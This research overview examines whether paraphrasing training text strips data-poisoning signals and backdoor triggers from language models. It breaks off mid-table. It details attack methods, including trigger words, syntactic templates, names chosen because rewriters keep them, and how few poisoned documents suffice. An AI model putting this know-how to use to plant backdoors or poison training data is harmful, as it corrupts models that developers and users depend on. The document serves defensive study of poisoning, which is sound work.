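# Which poisoning signals survive when training text is paraphrased

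## How poisoning works and what paraphrasing can do to it

Large language models learn from text in two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large collection of documents, most of them from the open web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as answering questions. Nobody reads most of this text before training, and some of it comes from strangers. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. One proposed remedy is to have a second model, the rewriter, paraphrase each document while keeping its meaning, and to train on the result in the hope that paraphrasing removes the attacker's signal.

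Suppose a company trains a classifier to label film reviews positive or negative. An attacker adds training reviews that contain the made-up word "quorlix" and are labelled "positive", whatever the reviewer thought of the film. The classifier learns to associate the word with the label. It still works as well as before on ordinary reviews, so routine testing finds nothing wrong, but it labels a scathing review containing "quorlix" positive. The word is the trigger, the input feature that switches on the planted behaviour. The payload is what the poisoned examples teach the model to do, which here is to answer "positive". A planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature is called a backdoor. To measure it, a researcher might add the trigger to 200 negative test reviews. If the classifier labels 190 of them positive, the attack success rate is 95%. An unpoisoned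 classifier also mislabels a few negative reviews, so the researcher needs to compare this rate with a clean model's.

Attacks on chat models work the same way. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) cites one in which the trigger was the name "OpenAI" and the payload was a negative tone. Poisoning 0.1% of the fine-tuning data raised the share of negative responses from 0% to 40%. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists single tokens, whole sentences and writing styles as possible triggers. Some poisoning uses no trigger, because documents that repeat a false claim can teach a model to repeat it to everyone.

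### Training text, test inputs and safety rewriting

Defenders use rewriting in three ways, and results for one do not apply to the others. They can paraphrase the training text before training a model on it. They can paraphrase each input to the trained model, hoping to break any trigger it contains. Or they can use safety rewriting, in which the rewriter is instructed to remove harmful content even where that changes the meaning.

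Many published "paraphrase defences" work on inputs. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (2021), the defender translates an input into German and back while the model is running. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) uses the same German round trip as a baseline and states the assumption that paraphrasing removes triggers but preserves the meaning of normal text, so a change in the model's response reveals a poisoned input. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) classifies ParaFuzz, a similar method, as test-time detection. The assumption can fail. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an emoji trigger still had an attack success rate of 94.92% after paraphrasing, and the paraphrasing cut the model's pass rate on clean prompts from 82.81% to 66.41%.

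Such a number doesn't show how well rewording training data prevents poisoning. Suppose a trigger survives rewording three times in ten. If prompts are reworded at test time, the backdoor can fire on only three attempts in ten. If the training data is reworded instead, three-tenths of the poisoned examples still pair the trigger with the payload, and a model may learn the whole backdoor from those. The attacker later types the trigger into a prompt that nobody rewords. Rewording can also work better on training data than on prompts, because a feature that usually survives in a single prompt may become less effective in training data if the rewriter also adds it to clean examples. Halloran and Bhatt wrote in May 2026 that, to their knowledge, earlier evaluations of rewriting had covered only attacks that involve no training.

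Their own main method is safety rewriting. The rewriter receives a general safety instruction and, for each training example, a few similar harmless texts to imitate. Averaged over five backdoor attacks and four models, this method reduced the attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. The safety instruction without the harmless texts gave 40.2%, and a paraphrasing method from the test-time literature, which they applied to the training data for comparison, gave 41.0%. The closeness of these last two results suggests that ordinary rewording accounted for much of the drop, though an average over five attacks can hide large differences between them. The safety rewriting result is also confounded because the payload in these attacks was compliance with harmful requests. A rewriter that cleans up the harmful answer lowers the attack success rate even if it leaves every trigger in place, so the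 result is weak evidence about which signals a paraphrase destroys.

### Rewriters that nobody installed for defence

Poisoned web pages may be paraphrased even when nobody is trying to remove the poison. Developers rephrase web text to improve it, because much of the web is badly written and good text is running short. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced this practice for pre-training under the name WRAP. An off-the-shelf model with 7 billion parameters rephrased pages from a cleaned web crawl in four styles: very simple prose, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. Mixing the rephrased text with the original made pre-training about three times faster.

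They also measured how rephrasing changed the text, and the results are close to what a defender would want. By a standard numerical comparison of sentence meanings, a page and its rephrased version were much closer than two random pages, but the style and grammar changed. Rephrasing in a Wikipedia style raised the reading level from about grade seven or eight to grade ten and produced more deeply nested sentences, while the question-and-answer versions were simpler than the originals.

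The practice has grown a lot since. The Nemotron-CC project alone rephrased two trillion tokens, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). NVIDIA then applied five rephrasing prompts to a further tier of web pages and got 2.1 trillion new tokens (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). In that model's larger successor, filtered and synthetic web text together supplied about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pre-training (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls rewrites a standard ingredient and estimates how much of the mix they should make up. For general web text, the best share rose with the computing budget, from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% in the largest.

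Paraphrasing done for other reasons can protect only the text it rewrites. If rewrites make up 32% of the training text, the other 68% is still original, and WRAP mixes original and rephrased text in equal parts. An exact string in the original text reaches the model unchanged. Paraphrasing could make the problem worse for a false claim, because if five prompts each produce a new version of the same page, the model may be trained on the claim five times in different wordings.

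Much of this rewriting also isn't strictly paraphrase. Niklaus and colleagues built FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, by turning web pages into tables, tutorials, lists of frequently asked questions and mathematical word problems. They chose these formats because they worked well. For example, models trained on the word problems averaged 15.31 on their benchmarks, against 13.14 for models trained on a plain Wikipedia-style paraphrase. Developers therefore have a commercial incentive to restructure text, and it is unclear how much of the source page a word problem keeps.

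### The rewriter as a noisy channel

A rewriter is a noisy channel, the engineering term for a line that garbles part of what passes through it. Some of the attacker's signal may survive in the rewritten text, up to a limit given by information theory.

Write Z for the attacker's signal (say, whether a given review is poisoned), T for the original text, M for its meaning and T′ for the reworded text. A perfect paraphraser works out M from T and then writes T′ from M alone. It may choose at random among wordings, but nothing in T apart from the meaning influences the choice. That gives a chain:

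Z → T → M → T′

The mutual information between two quantities, I(Z; T), is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. By the data-processing inequality, each further step along such a chain can preserve or reduce the information about Z but never increase it. The reason is simple enough. Each step has only the previous step's output to work from, and any randomness it adds has nothing to do with Z. Hence:

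I(Z; T′) ≤ I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; T)

The paraphrased text T′ contains no more information about the signal Z than the meaning M does. A reader can recover M from a faithful paraphrase, so T′ also contains no less, and I(Z; T′) = I(Z; M).

Poisoning signals fall into two groups. A surface signal lies in exact characters, words or word order, so a perfect paraphraser destroys it. A meaning-level signal lies in the content of the text, such as a claim that one airline is safer than another. A perfect paraphraser has to keep that content, so telling the rewriter to paraphrase more carefully will preserve the claim better.

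The argument depends heavily on the word "meaning", which has no precise boundary. A rewriter told to write like an encyclopaedia will discard a review's sarcasm or formality, while one told to respect the writer's voice will try to keep it, so the same trigger can count as surface or meaning depending on the instructions. Surface and meaning can also be correlated. If the attacker puts "quorlix" only into reviews of submarine films, then I(Z; M) is above zero, and the link between submarines and the label "positive" remains after the word disappears. A distributed signal, a slight tendency across many examples that no single example shows, may also put a little information into the meaning of each text. The inequality allows all of this information to survive paraphrasing, and it can add up over thousands of texts.

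In a classification task, the label doesn't pass through the rewriter, so paraphrasing can't correct it. If the poisoned reviews were negative ones labelled "positive", removing the trigger leaves ordinary labelling mistakes, which may reduce accuracy somewhat but don't give the attacker a way to trigger errors on demand. The inequality also limits only the information that gets through from the attacker, so a rewriter with its own bias can add a signal that wasn't in the original text.

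Real rewriters keep some wording they should change and lose some content they should keep. They copy unknown words because these look like product names, which a careful rewriter keeps. Maini and colleagues gave their rewriter at most 300 tokens at a time because longer passages often lost information. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rephrased documents averaged 708 tokens while typical originals averaged 1,243, although a 1,024-token cap on the output must explain some of that difference. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues measured both faults in one test. A nonsense trigger survived intact in 6.7% of rephrased documents and a planted claim survived in 65.3%, whereas a perfect paraphraser would have removed every trigger and kept every claim.

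Some of the content lost in paraphrasing may be false. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model that Maini and colleagues trained only on rephrased text scored 44.0% on it, against 33.5% for one trained on the original crawl, and mixing original text back in lowered the score to 40.6%. They suspect that the rewriter corrects misconceptions as it paraphrases. If so, it corrects some false claims without being instructed to, but defenders can't count on this for claims it has no knowledge about.

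### Removal and dilution

A rewriter can weaken a backdoor by deleting the trigger from poisoned examples or by adding it to clean ones.

In the film-review example, there are 10,000 training reviews, and half of the clean ones are positive. This time the trigger is a feature that a rewriter might add unprompted, such as opening with a subordinate clause ("When the lights go down, ..."). The attacker has poisoned 500 reviews, all of which have the feature and the label "positive". For simplicity, no clean review has the feature before rewriting. After rewriting, 300 of the poisoned reviews still have the feature, and the rewriter has also added it to 950 of the 9,500 clean ones, 475 of which are positive.

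| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned reviews with the feature | 500 | 300 |
| Clean reviews with the feature | 0 | 950 |
| All reviews with the feature | 500 | 1,250 |
| Of these, labelled positive | 500 | 775 |
| Share labelled positive | 100% | 62% |

The feature predicted the label perfectly before rewriting but barely better than chance afterwards, because 51% of the reviews without the feature were also positive.

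Dilution caused most of that drop. With removal alone, 300 reviews would have the feature and all 300 would be positive, so the rule "feature means positive" would still have no exceptions, only fewer examples. With dilution alone, the positive share would fall to 975 out of 1,450, or 67%. Mutual information follows the same pattern: the feature carries an average of 0.048 bits per review about the label at the start, 0.028 after removal alone, and under 0.004 after both.

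An odd trigger such as "quorlix" cannot be diluted, because no rewriter will add that word to a clean review. The rewriter can easily delete it, but every remaining copy is still paired with "positive". A natural trigger may often survive paraphrasing but lose most of its effect through dilution.

### Survival in the text and survival in the model

The text survival rate is the share of poisoned documents in which a checker still finds the signal after rewriting. In the example it is 300 out of 500, or 60%, and it would be the same if "quorlix" had survived in 300 reviews. A model would learn a perfect rule from the "quorlix" dataset but almost nothing from the one in the example. The rate misses this difference because it counts only poisoned documents and leaves out what the rewriter did to the clean ones.

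Even a signal that reaches the model undamaged can fade later. Graf and colleagues mixed short texts favouring one brand over a rival, Boeing over Airbus for instance, into pre-training data, with no rewriter involved. They then checked how often a model gave the higher probability to statements on the attacker's side. In a model of 1.3 billion parameters the figure rose from 52.5% without poison to 71.5% when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens. After a round of fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples it was 54.0%, against 51.3% for the unpoisoned model. Every word of the poison had been in the training data, and most of the effect was gone. (These are small models by current standards, though in this experiment the larger ones shed more of the poison in fine-tuning than the smaller ones did.)

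A low text survival rate doesn't guarantee safety either, because a small remnant can be enough. In the same experiment, Graf and colleagues cut the poison a hundredfold, to 0.001% of tokens, and the model still favoured the attacker's brand 63.7% of the time before fine-tuning. A rewriter that destroyed 99 of every 100 poisoned passages and left the other intact would make about the same cut and leave more than half of the shift toward that brand in place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models on between 6 and 260 billion tokens and found that an attack needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is. Graf and colleagues use 250 documents as the working threshold, which an attacker who plants 5,000 would still meet after a rewriter removed 95% of them.

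Paraphrasing can also delete the trigger but keep the payload, the harmful answer that followed it. A count of surviving triggers would then make the defense look successful, but the model now trains on harmful answers to ordinary-looking questions and may learn to give them without any trigger. The attacker can no longer use the trigger to control when the model misbehaves, but the model may misbehave more widely, which at least makes the problem easier to notice.

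Lastly, a checker can only count signals it can recognise. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 12,000 examples from each of five datasets, one clean and four poisoned with different targets, including Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. Given a new example, it identified the right dataset 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Because the signal in any one text is so faint, an inspector could compare a document before and after paraphrasing, see nothing suspicious in either version, and still not know what a model would learn from ten thousand such documents.

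## Inserted words and fixed phrases in fine-tuning data

A trigger made of a fixed word or phrase should be the easiest kind for a paraphraser to remove, because it adds nothing to the meaning of the surrounding text. A checker can also count the surviving copies by searching for the string. Attackers still use these triggers because a model needs few examples to learn one.

### Why a model learns a repeated word so easily

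Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, explain backdoors as a form of memorisation. Language models tend to memorise passages that occur many times in their training data. Poisoned texts all differ from one another, but they share one element, and the model memorises the link between that element and the attacker's output. The element can be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style. Its duplication frequency is the share of training examples that contain it:

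Q(e) = N(e) / N

Here N(e) is the number of examples containing the element e, and N is the total number of examples. They prove that an upper bound on the model's error at the attacker's task falls as the trigger becomes more frequent. A rare trigger could still work, because this is only an upper bound. They also tested BERT, a small language model from 2018, on sentences from film reviews. Putting a nonsense word into 0.85% of the examples gave an attack success rate of 89.5%, and putting it into 5% gave 100%.

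Besides appearing often, a trigger predicts the label perfectly. Frequency alone can't explain its effect, since "the" appears in almost every review without acting as a trigger. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measure how well a token predicts the label using the conditional entropy H(y | t), the uncertainty that remains about the label y once one knows that the text contains the token t. With two equally common labels, the uncertainty starts at one bit. If 270 of the 300 reviews containing "superb" are positive, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits for reviews with that word. It falls to zero for a trigger that occurs only in poisoned reviews. Most words in ordinary review data predict the label poorly, so the trigger is the best predictor available.

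To test how much a single clue can influence a classifier, the researchers inserted a date into every training review of one class. They fine-tuned the classifier with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing a model's original weights and training a small set of added ones. When they put a date into all 25,000 test reviews, the classifier assigned 24,686 of them to that class. The base model had assigned 14,003.

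Models learn some trigger phrases less reliably than others. For *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, Li, Huang and colleagues trained four chat models to slant the tone of their answers when a trigger appeared. A single inserted word worked in 65% to 92% of tests, depending on the model, but a trigger built on the year 2024 worked in only 5% to 13%. The researchers suspect that a year is too ordinary to stand out. Backdoors can also respond to more than the exact trigger used in training, as those in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) did, so a trigger that paraphrasing only partly changes might still help the attacker.

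Defenders can also look for repetition. Wang and colleagues first train a model on the suspect data and list the elements that occur in more than 0.5% of examples. In one dataset this cut 15,104 words to 368 candidates. They then add each candidate to examples that lack it. If this makes the model assign at least 85% of them to one label, they delete every training example that contains the candidate and retrain. Across three datasets and four kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 93.4% to 11.2%. Models trained with every poisoned example removed still averaged about 10% because of ordinary mistakes, so the defence removed nearly all of the backdoors' effect.

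### Rewriting poisoned instructions

Halloran and Bhatt applied rewriting to chat models. They fine-tuned four of them, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 800 examples each. Half of the examples were poisoned, with a trigger in the user's instruction and compliance with a harmful request as the payload. They used five attacks:

- the made-up word "BadMagic" at a random position
- "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of the instruction (originally a topic trigger, here a fixed phrase)
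- "Current year: 2024" at the start
- one trigger chosen at random from several
- several triggers scattered through the same instruction

Halloran and Bhatt rewrote the data before training with a single 8-billion-parameter model, a version of Llama with its refusal behaviour removed, presumably so that it would rewrite harmful text instead of declining. They compared a bare request to paraphrase with two safety-rewriting prompts. Dynamic Prompt Rewriting, which comes from work on test-time attacks, asks for text that is secure and relevant to the task. Their own prompt says that an attacker has tampered with the text and asks for a harmless version. Their main method adds retrieved benign examples to this second prompt.

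They also ran an experiment without triggers, mixing openly harmful examples into 5,000 training examples at a rate of 2%. They then measured how often each model complied with 323 harmful requests from a standard safety test. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Treatment of the training data | Backdoor: triggered requests not refused | No trigger: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
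| No poison | not reported | 13.1% |
| Poisoned, not rewritten | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Dynamic Prompt Rewriting | 42.9% | 44.4% |
| Safety prompt | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Safety prompt with retrieved examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

All four kinds of rewriting beat the other defences against the backdoors on average. The best of the others was CleanGen, which filters suspicious tokens while the trained model is writing its answer. It left an attack success rate of 49.0%, and none of the rest got below 67%. CleanGen had the lowest rate on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with 14.7% against 16.5% for the retrieval method.

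Only the paraphrase row bears on what rewording with the meaning intact can do, since the retrieved examples steer the rewriter towards different content.

### How the retrieval method works

The method needs a collection of harmless text, and Halloran and Bhatt used a public dataset called UltraFeedback. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. For each training example, the system computes a vector, finds the three nearest harmless texts, and adds them to the safety prompt.

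Two theorems compare this with using the safety instruction alone. They treat the rewriter as having a hidden mode, benign (B) or malicious (M), and assume that the context affects the output only by making one mode more likely. Write c⁻ for the instruction plus the training example, b for the retrieved texts, and c⁺ for all of these together. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(B | c⁺) / P(M | c⁺) = [P(b | B) / P(b | M)] × [P(B | c⁻) / P(M | c⁻)]

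The crucial assumption is that harmless texts are more probable in the benign mode than in the malicious one, which makes the first ratio on the right greater than 1 and so raises the odds of the benign mode. If those odds start at 3 to 1 and the retrieved texts are twice as probable in the benign mode as in the malicious one, the odds become 6 to 1, and the probability of the benign mode rises from 75% to 86%. If the texts are only 1% more probable, it rises to 75.2%. The first theorem covers both cases because it guarantees an increase without specifying its size.

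The second theorem extends this to the rewritten text. The gain in the probability of a benign output is the increase in the probability of the benign mode, multiplied by how much more often that mode produces benign text. Halloran and Bhatt state a strict improvement, but their proof shows only that the second factor is not negative. A strict improvement also requires it to be positive, which seems a mild condition.

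I would put less weight on the mathematics than on the experiment, because the assumption does nearly all the work.

The equation treats the retrieved texts as independent of the training example once the mode is fixed, although the retriever picks them because they resemble it. The harmless texts nearest to a request about poisons may well be about toxicology and might do little to favour the benign mode. The theorems also don't cover triggers, so a benign rewrite can still contain the trigger "BadMagic".

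The method adds little time at this scale. For the largest model and the scattered-trigger attack, training and testing took 4.68 minutes with no defence, 6.43 with paraphrasing, 6.48 with retrieval and 33.67 with CleanGen. Retrieval and rewriting took 1.13 minutes for 800 examples, so at the same rate 100,000 examples would take about 2.4 hours on one graphics card. The defender does this only once, whereas CleanGen slows every query, making the model nearly a hundred times slower at answering. On a clean instruction dataset, paraphrasing raised average benchmark performance for three of the four models and lowered it by 0.2% for the other.

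### What the remaining 41% consists of

Graf and colleagues found a nonsense trigger intact in only 6.7% of rephrased web pages, so 41.0% looks high for triggers that are mostly fixed strings. Some copies probably survived. A careful paraphraser has a reason to keep "Current year: 2024" because it reads like information. With half of the dataset poisoned, even a 5% text survival rate would leave 20 triggered examples out of 800, or 2.5%, and Wang and colleagues got 95% success on BERT by poisoning 1%. Halloran and Bhatt don't report the text survival rate. They also don't give separate results for the five attacks, so it's unclear whether the meaningful phrases accounted for most of the 41.0%.

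The harmful answers may matter more than the triggers. The attack success rate here counts every triggered request that the model doesn't refuse, so a model that complies with or without the trigger gets the same score as one with a working backdoor. In the experiment without triggers, paraphrasing lowered average compliance with harmful requests only from 69.1% to 61.9%, and it didn't help the two Llama models. The larger Llama model complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before poisoning, 72.0% after it, and 73.3% when the poisoned data had been paraphrased. A hundred harmful examples were enough to do this. The backdoor datasets contained 400, so a paraphraser that deleted every trigger but kept the answers could still have produced a very compliant model.

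If this explanation is right, the figure should, if anything, be above 41%. The clean half of the data may explain why it is lower. Halloran and Bhatt took their poisoned data from BackdoorLLM, where Mistral-7B answered 84.5% of harmful requests before poisoning but only 57.6% of untriggered ones afterwards. That drop suggests the clean examples included refusals. Without the triggers, the model would be trained on similar harmful requests that are answered in one half of the data and refused in the other, so it might well comply a little less than half the time.

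Some of the 41% may also predate the poisoning. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B complied with 34.1% of their harmful requests before they poisoned it. Afterwards it complied with 84.4% of triggered requests and 36.0% of untriggered ones. In Halloran and Bhatt's closest model, Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrasing the data reduced compliance with triggered requests from 84.2% to 47.0%. If that model also complies with about 36% of untriggered requests, paraphrasing removed roughly three-quarters of the backdoor's effect. This is only a rough estimate because the models differ.

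Testing the same models on the same requests without the trigger would do much to distinguish these explanations. A rate near 41% would suggest general compliance, while a much lower rate would suggest that the triggers survived. Halloran and Bhatt don't report that test.

They also leave unclear which parts of each training example they rewrote. Their algorithm takes a whole example as input, but their safety prompt refers only to a query. This matters little for plain paraphrase, because a harmful answer stays harmful whether or not it is reworded, but it matters a lot for safety rewriting. If they rewrote only the instructions, the model was trained on harmless questions paired with the original harmful answers, which would make the weak results of the safety prompt without retrieval less surprising.

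### Which inserted words survive

Classification avoids part of this problem, since the payload is just a label. Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted one token into short film reviews, always of the same class, and had two models paraphrase the reviews before training a small classifier on them. Paraphrasing reduced the share of test reviews they could manipulate from 50.1% to 18.8%. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a version of this work for a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, calls paraphrasing a partial defence that works against easy insertions. The table shows how often each kind of token survived and how often the attack still worked after paraphrasing.

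| Inserted token | Survival, Llama-3-8B | Survival, Qwen2-7B | Manipulation, Llama-3-8B | Manipulation, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | 18.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Colour | 15.9% | 5.7% | 21.1% | 17.9% |
| Date | 12.0% | 11.0% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 9.9% | 4.9% | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| HTML tag | 6.7% | 3.1% | 21.5% | 18.9% |

The manipulation rate hardly depends on how often the inserted tokens survive. With Qwen2-7B as the rewriter, country names survived almost seven times as often as HTML tags, yet the attack worked equally well with both. Ordinary classification errors could explain this. The same classifier, trained on clean paraphrased reviews, got 24% of the original test reviews wrong with no attack at all. If the manipulation rate includes such errors, the 18.8% rate after paraphrasing may be close to the minimum. The 50.1% rate before paraphrasing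 may be close to the maximum, because a token that forces every review into one class makes only half of the predictions wrong when the classes are equally common. If so, the attacks had almost complete control over the classifier's predictions, and paraphrasing removed nearly all of it.

Names were much harder to remove. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis covering the same experiments, gives examples. When a stray "Aquamarine" appeared at the end of a negative review, the paraphrase used it as the film's title. A stray "Argentina" turned a review of an unnamed biopic into a review of a biopic about Argentina. A stray date, however, disappeared. The rewriter turned the names from surface signals into part of each review's meaning, so a second paraphrase would probably keep them.

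In further tests with eight names and figures, including "Shakespeare", "Harvard" and "$5", Mistral-7B kept the insertion 66.8% of the time on average, Llama-3-8B 56.7% and Qwen2-7B 46.9%. "Shakespeare" survived 82% of the time in one setting. A larger model was only slightly better at removing insertions. Llama-3-70B kept "Tokyo" in about 75% of one dataset's reviews, compared with 79% for Llama-3-8B. Gemma-7B kept only 14.6% of the insertions, but it often produced fragments instead of paraphrases. Grammar-correction tools were less effective than the paraphrasers, leaving 70% to 95% of the insertions in place.

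Qwen2-7B kept country names 21% of the time in the first experiment but "Tokyo" 61% to 81% of the time in the later one, and Mateos Salles and colleagues don't explain the gap. Some of the later rewriters, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, were base models not trained to follow instructions, so a better paraphraser might drop more of the names.

The attack can still work after paraphrasing if the inserted names usually survive. Mateos Salles and colleagues picked eight combinations of rewriter, dataset and token pair in which more than 75% of the insertions survived. They poisoned 70% of the training examples, giving each class its own token, and paraphrased the result. Adding the opposite class's token to a test review then changed the classifier's prediction in 62.4% to 85.2% of cases, and accuracy fell to 3% or less in most of the eight combinations. Mateos Salles takes this as evidence that the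 much lower survival rates in the table are dangerous too, but the experiment included no combination with survival below 75%. It supports the narrower conclusion that an attacker can retain most of the control by picking a name the rewriter tends to keep.

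## A sentence structure as the trigger

A trigger can also consist of grammar alone. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to react to a sentence's grammatical structure, whatever its topic, so a checker has no fixed string to search for. This was the first attack of its kind, and researchers still test defences against its original template, as in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026).

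The template is a subordinate clause, a comma and then a main clause, as in "If you add salt, the soup tastes better." "The soup tastes better if you add salt" doesn't fit because the main clause comes first. In the notation used by grammar-parsing software, the template is S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), where SBAR is the subordinate clause ("If you add salt"), NP is a noun phrase ("the soup") and VP is a verb phrase ("tastes better").

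Qi and colleagues chose this template because it was rare. They counted the structures in the training sentences and took the least common of the twenty that their paraphrasing model, SCPN, handles well. SCPN takes a sentence and a template and writes a paraphrase that fits the template. They used it to rewrite some of the training sentences in the chosen template, discarded the clumsiest results and gave the rest the attacker's label. An attacker triggers the backdoor by rewriting an input in the same template.

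They poisoned 20% of the training data for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. In a third test they poisoned 30% and then fine-tuned BERT again on clean data. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Dataset | Training examples | Attacker's label | LSTM | BERT | BERT, fine-tuned again on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 6,920 | Positive | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.5% |
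| OLID (offensive language) | 11,916 | Not offensive | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| AG's News (news topics) | 108,000 | World | 98.5% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

BERT's accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell only from 92.2% to 90.9%.

A fifth of the training data is a lot for an outsider to control. In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) poisoned 1% and kept every label correct, so only truly positive reviews received the template. The attack's success rate on SST-2 was 30.9%. When labels are correct, the content of a review already explains its label, so the model learns less from the structure.

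### Rewording the test inputs

Qi and colleagues tried two sentence-level defences on SST-2, which changed the test inputs and left the poisoned training text as it was. The first translated the inputs from English into Chinese and back. On BERT, this cut the success rate of inserted nonsense words from 100% to 49.9%, but the syntactic trigger's success rate fell only from 98.2% to 91.6%.

Qi and colleagues designed the second defence specifically against their own attack. They used SCPN to convert every test sentence to a very common structure, a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, and the attack's success rate fell to 62.0%. Some of the remaining successes are ordinary classification errors. Both defences reduced accuracy on clean reviews from 90.9% to about 80%, so they call them impractical.

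Li, He and colleagues (2024) tested the same two methods as detectors in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, with French as the intermediate language and five different templates as triggers. Such a detector presumably flags a sentence if the predicted label changes after rewording. On SST-2 with BERT, conversion caught between 21% and 52% of the poisoned sentences, but translation caught only between 0.3% and 9.5%, depending on the template, so translating a sentence into another language and back is evidently a weak way to disturb its structure.

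### Why the structure should be fragile, and why it may last

In theory, paraphrasing should destroy this trigger. The two soup sentences mean the same thing, so a perfect paraphraser's output wouldn't depend on which one it was given, and the template would be equally common in poisoned and clean text. A paraphraser that tends to write nested sentences, like the Wikipedia-style one that Maini and colleagues used, might even dilute the trigger by adding opening clauses to many clean examples.

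Real rewriters often work sentence by sentence and change the words more readily than the order of the clauses. They sometimes have good reason to keep the order, because an opening clause sets the scene, and a writer who puts "when the lights went down" first usually wants the reader to know it first. There is especially little reason to move the clause when translating into Chinese, which also normally puts "when", "if" and "because" clauses before the main clause. That may explain some of the 91.6%.

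SCPN also paraphrases poorly, which complicates the theory. In *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger*, Hou, Yue and colleagues (2024) compared its output with the original sentences using a standard measure of similarity in meaning, on which they treat scores above 0.8 as high. SCPN's paraphrases scored 0.17 on SST-2 and 0.05 on AG's News. In one case, it turned "over and over again" into "when you get back, it's over". A faithful paraphrase of that sentence would have to keep the added reference to getting back. If SCPN tends to add the same kinds of content, poisoned text differs from clean text partly in meaning, and that difference can survive a paraphrase that rearranges every clause.

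### The words that come with the structure

A subordinate clause usually begins with a word such as "when", "if" or "because". Qi and colleagues print seven poisoned reviews, and two of them begin "When you see", although neither original contains "when" or "you". A classifier could learn to react to these words without learning any grammar. The words can also survive a paraphrase that removes the structure. For example, changing "If you add salt, the soup tastes better" back to "The soup tastes better if you add salt" removes the template but leaves "if".

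*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (2023) treats backdoor triggers in general as misleading correlations between a feature and a label. Gupta and colleagues measure this kind of correlation for single words with a z-score:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / f)

Here f is the number of training examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those examples with a given label, and p₀ is that label's share of the whole dataset. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and "when" occurs in 200 clean reviews, 100 of them positive, so its z-score is zero. If the attacker's template adds "when" to another 100 positive reviews, 200 of the 300 reviews containing it are positive, and z rises to 5.8. If a rewriter then adds "when" to 600 more reviews, half of them positive, z falls to 3.3.

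Gupta and colleagues built a defence on this score that deletes every word with a z-score above 3 from the training set. They tested it on SST-2 with 5% poisoning and correct labels. The syntactic attack's success rate fell from 49.9% to 33.9%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell by less than a point. The success rate of an attack that used a writing style as its trigger fell only from 31.5% to 27.9%. A template probably repeats the same few words, whereas a style can spread over many words, none of which predicts the label strongly.

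This is good evidence that word traces matter, but it doesn't show how much of the backdoor depends on them. Deleting "when" from the start of a sentence also damages its grammar, so the classifier may have lost part of the structure along with the word. The remaining 33.9% is close to the 30.9% that the attack achieved with a fifth as much poison, and both figures include some ordinary errors.

Li and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment, on test inputs. Their method keeps punctuation, rare words and grammatical words such as "if" and "though", and swaps the other words for ones that the classifier associates with a different label. The swaps usually change the prediction for a clean sentence but not for a poisoned one, because the trigger is still there. In one example, the backdoored classifier called "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain" positive. The method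 caught nearly all the poisoned sentences, with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) above 94% for syntactic triggers. The swaps also keep the clause order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of "when" from that of the structure around it. It does show that a rewriter could replace nearly all of the content words and still leave a working trigger.

### Larger models and a second trigger

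Syntactic triggers also work on much larger models. Hou and colleagues attacked three chat models, with 3, 8 and 72 billion parameters, and combined the old template with a second trigger, the subjunctive mood. A poisoned review might begin "If only it had" or "Were he to". They generated these sentences with a fine-tuned large language model instead of SCPN. They then repeated the two sentence-level defences, again on SST-2 test inputs. The table compares their success rates with those of Qi and colleagues for BERT.

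| Model | Trigger | No defence | Round-trip translation | Structure conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
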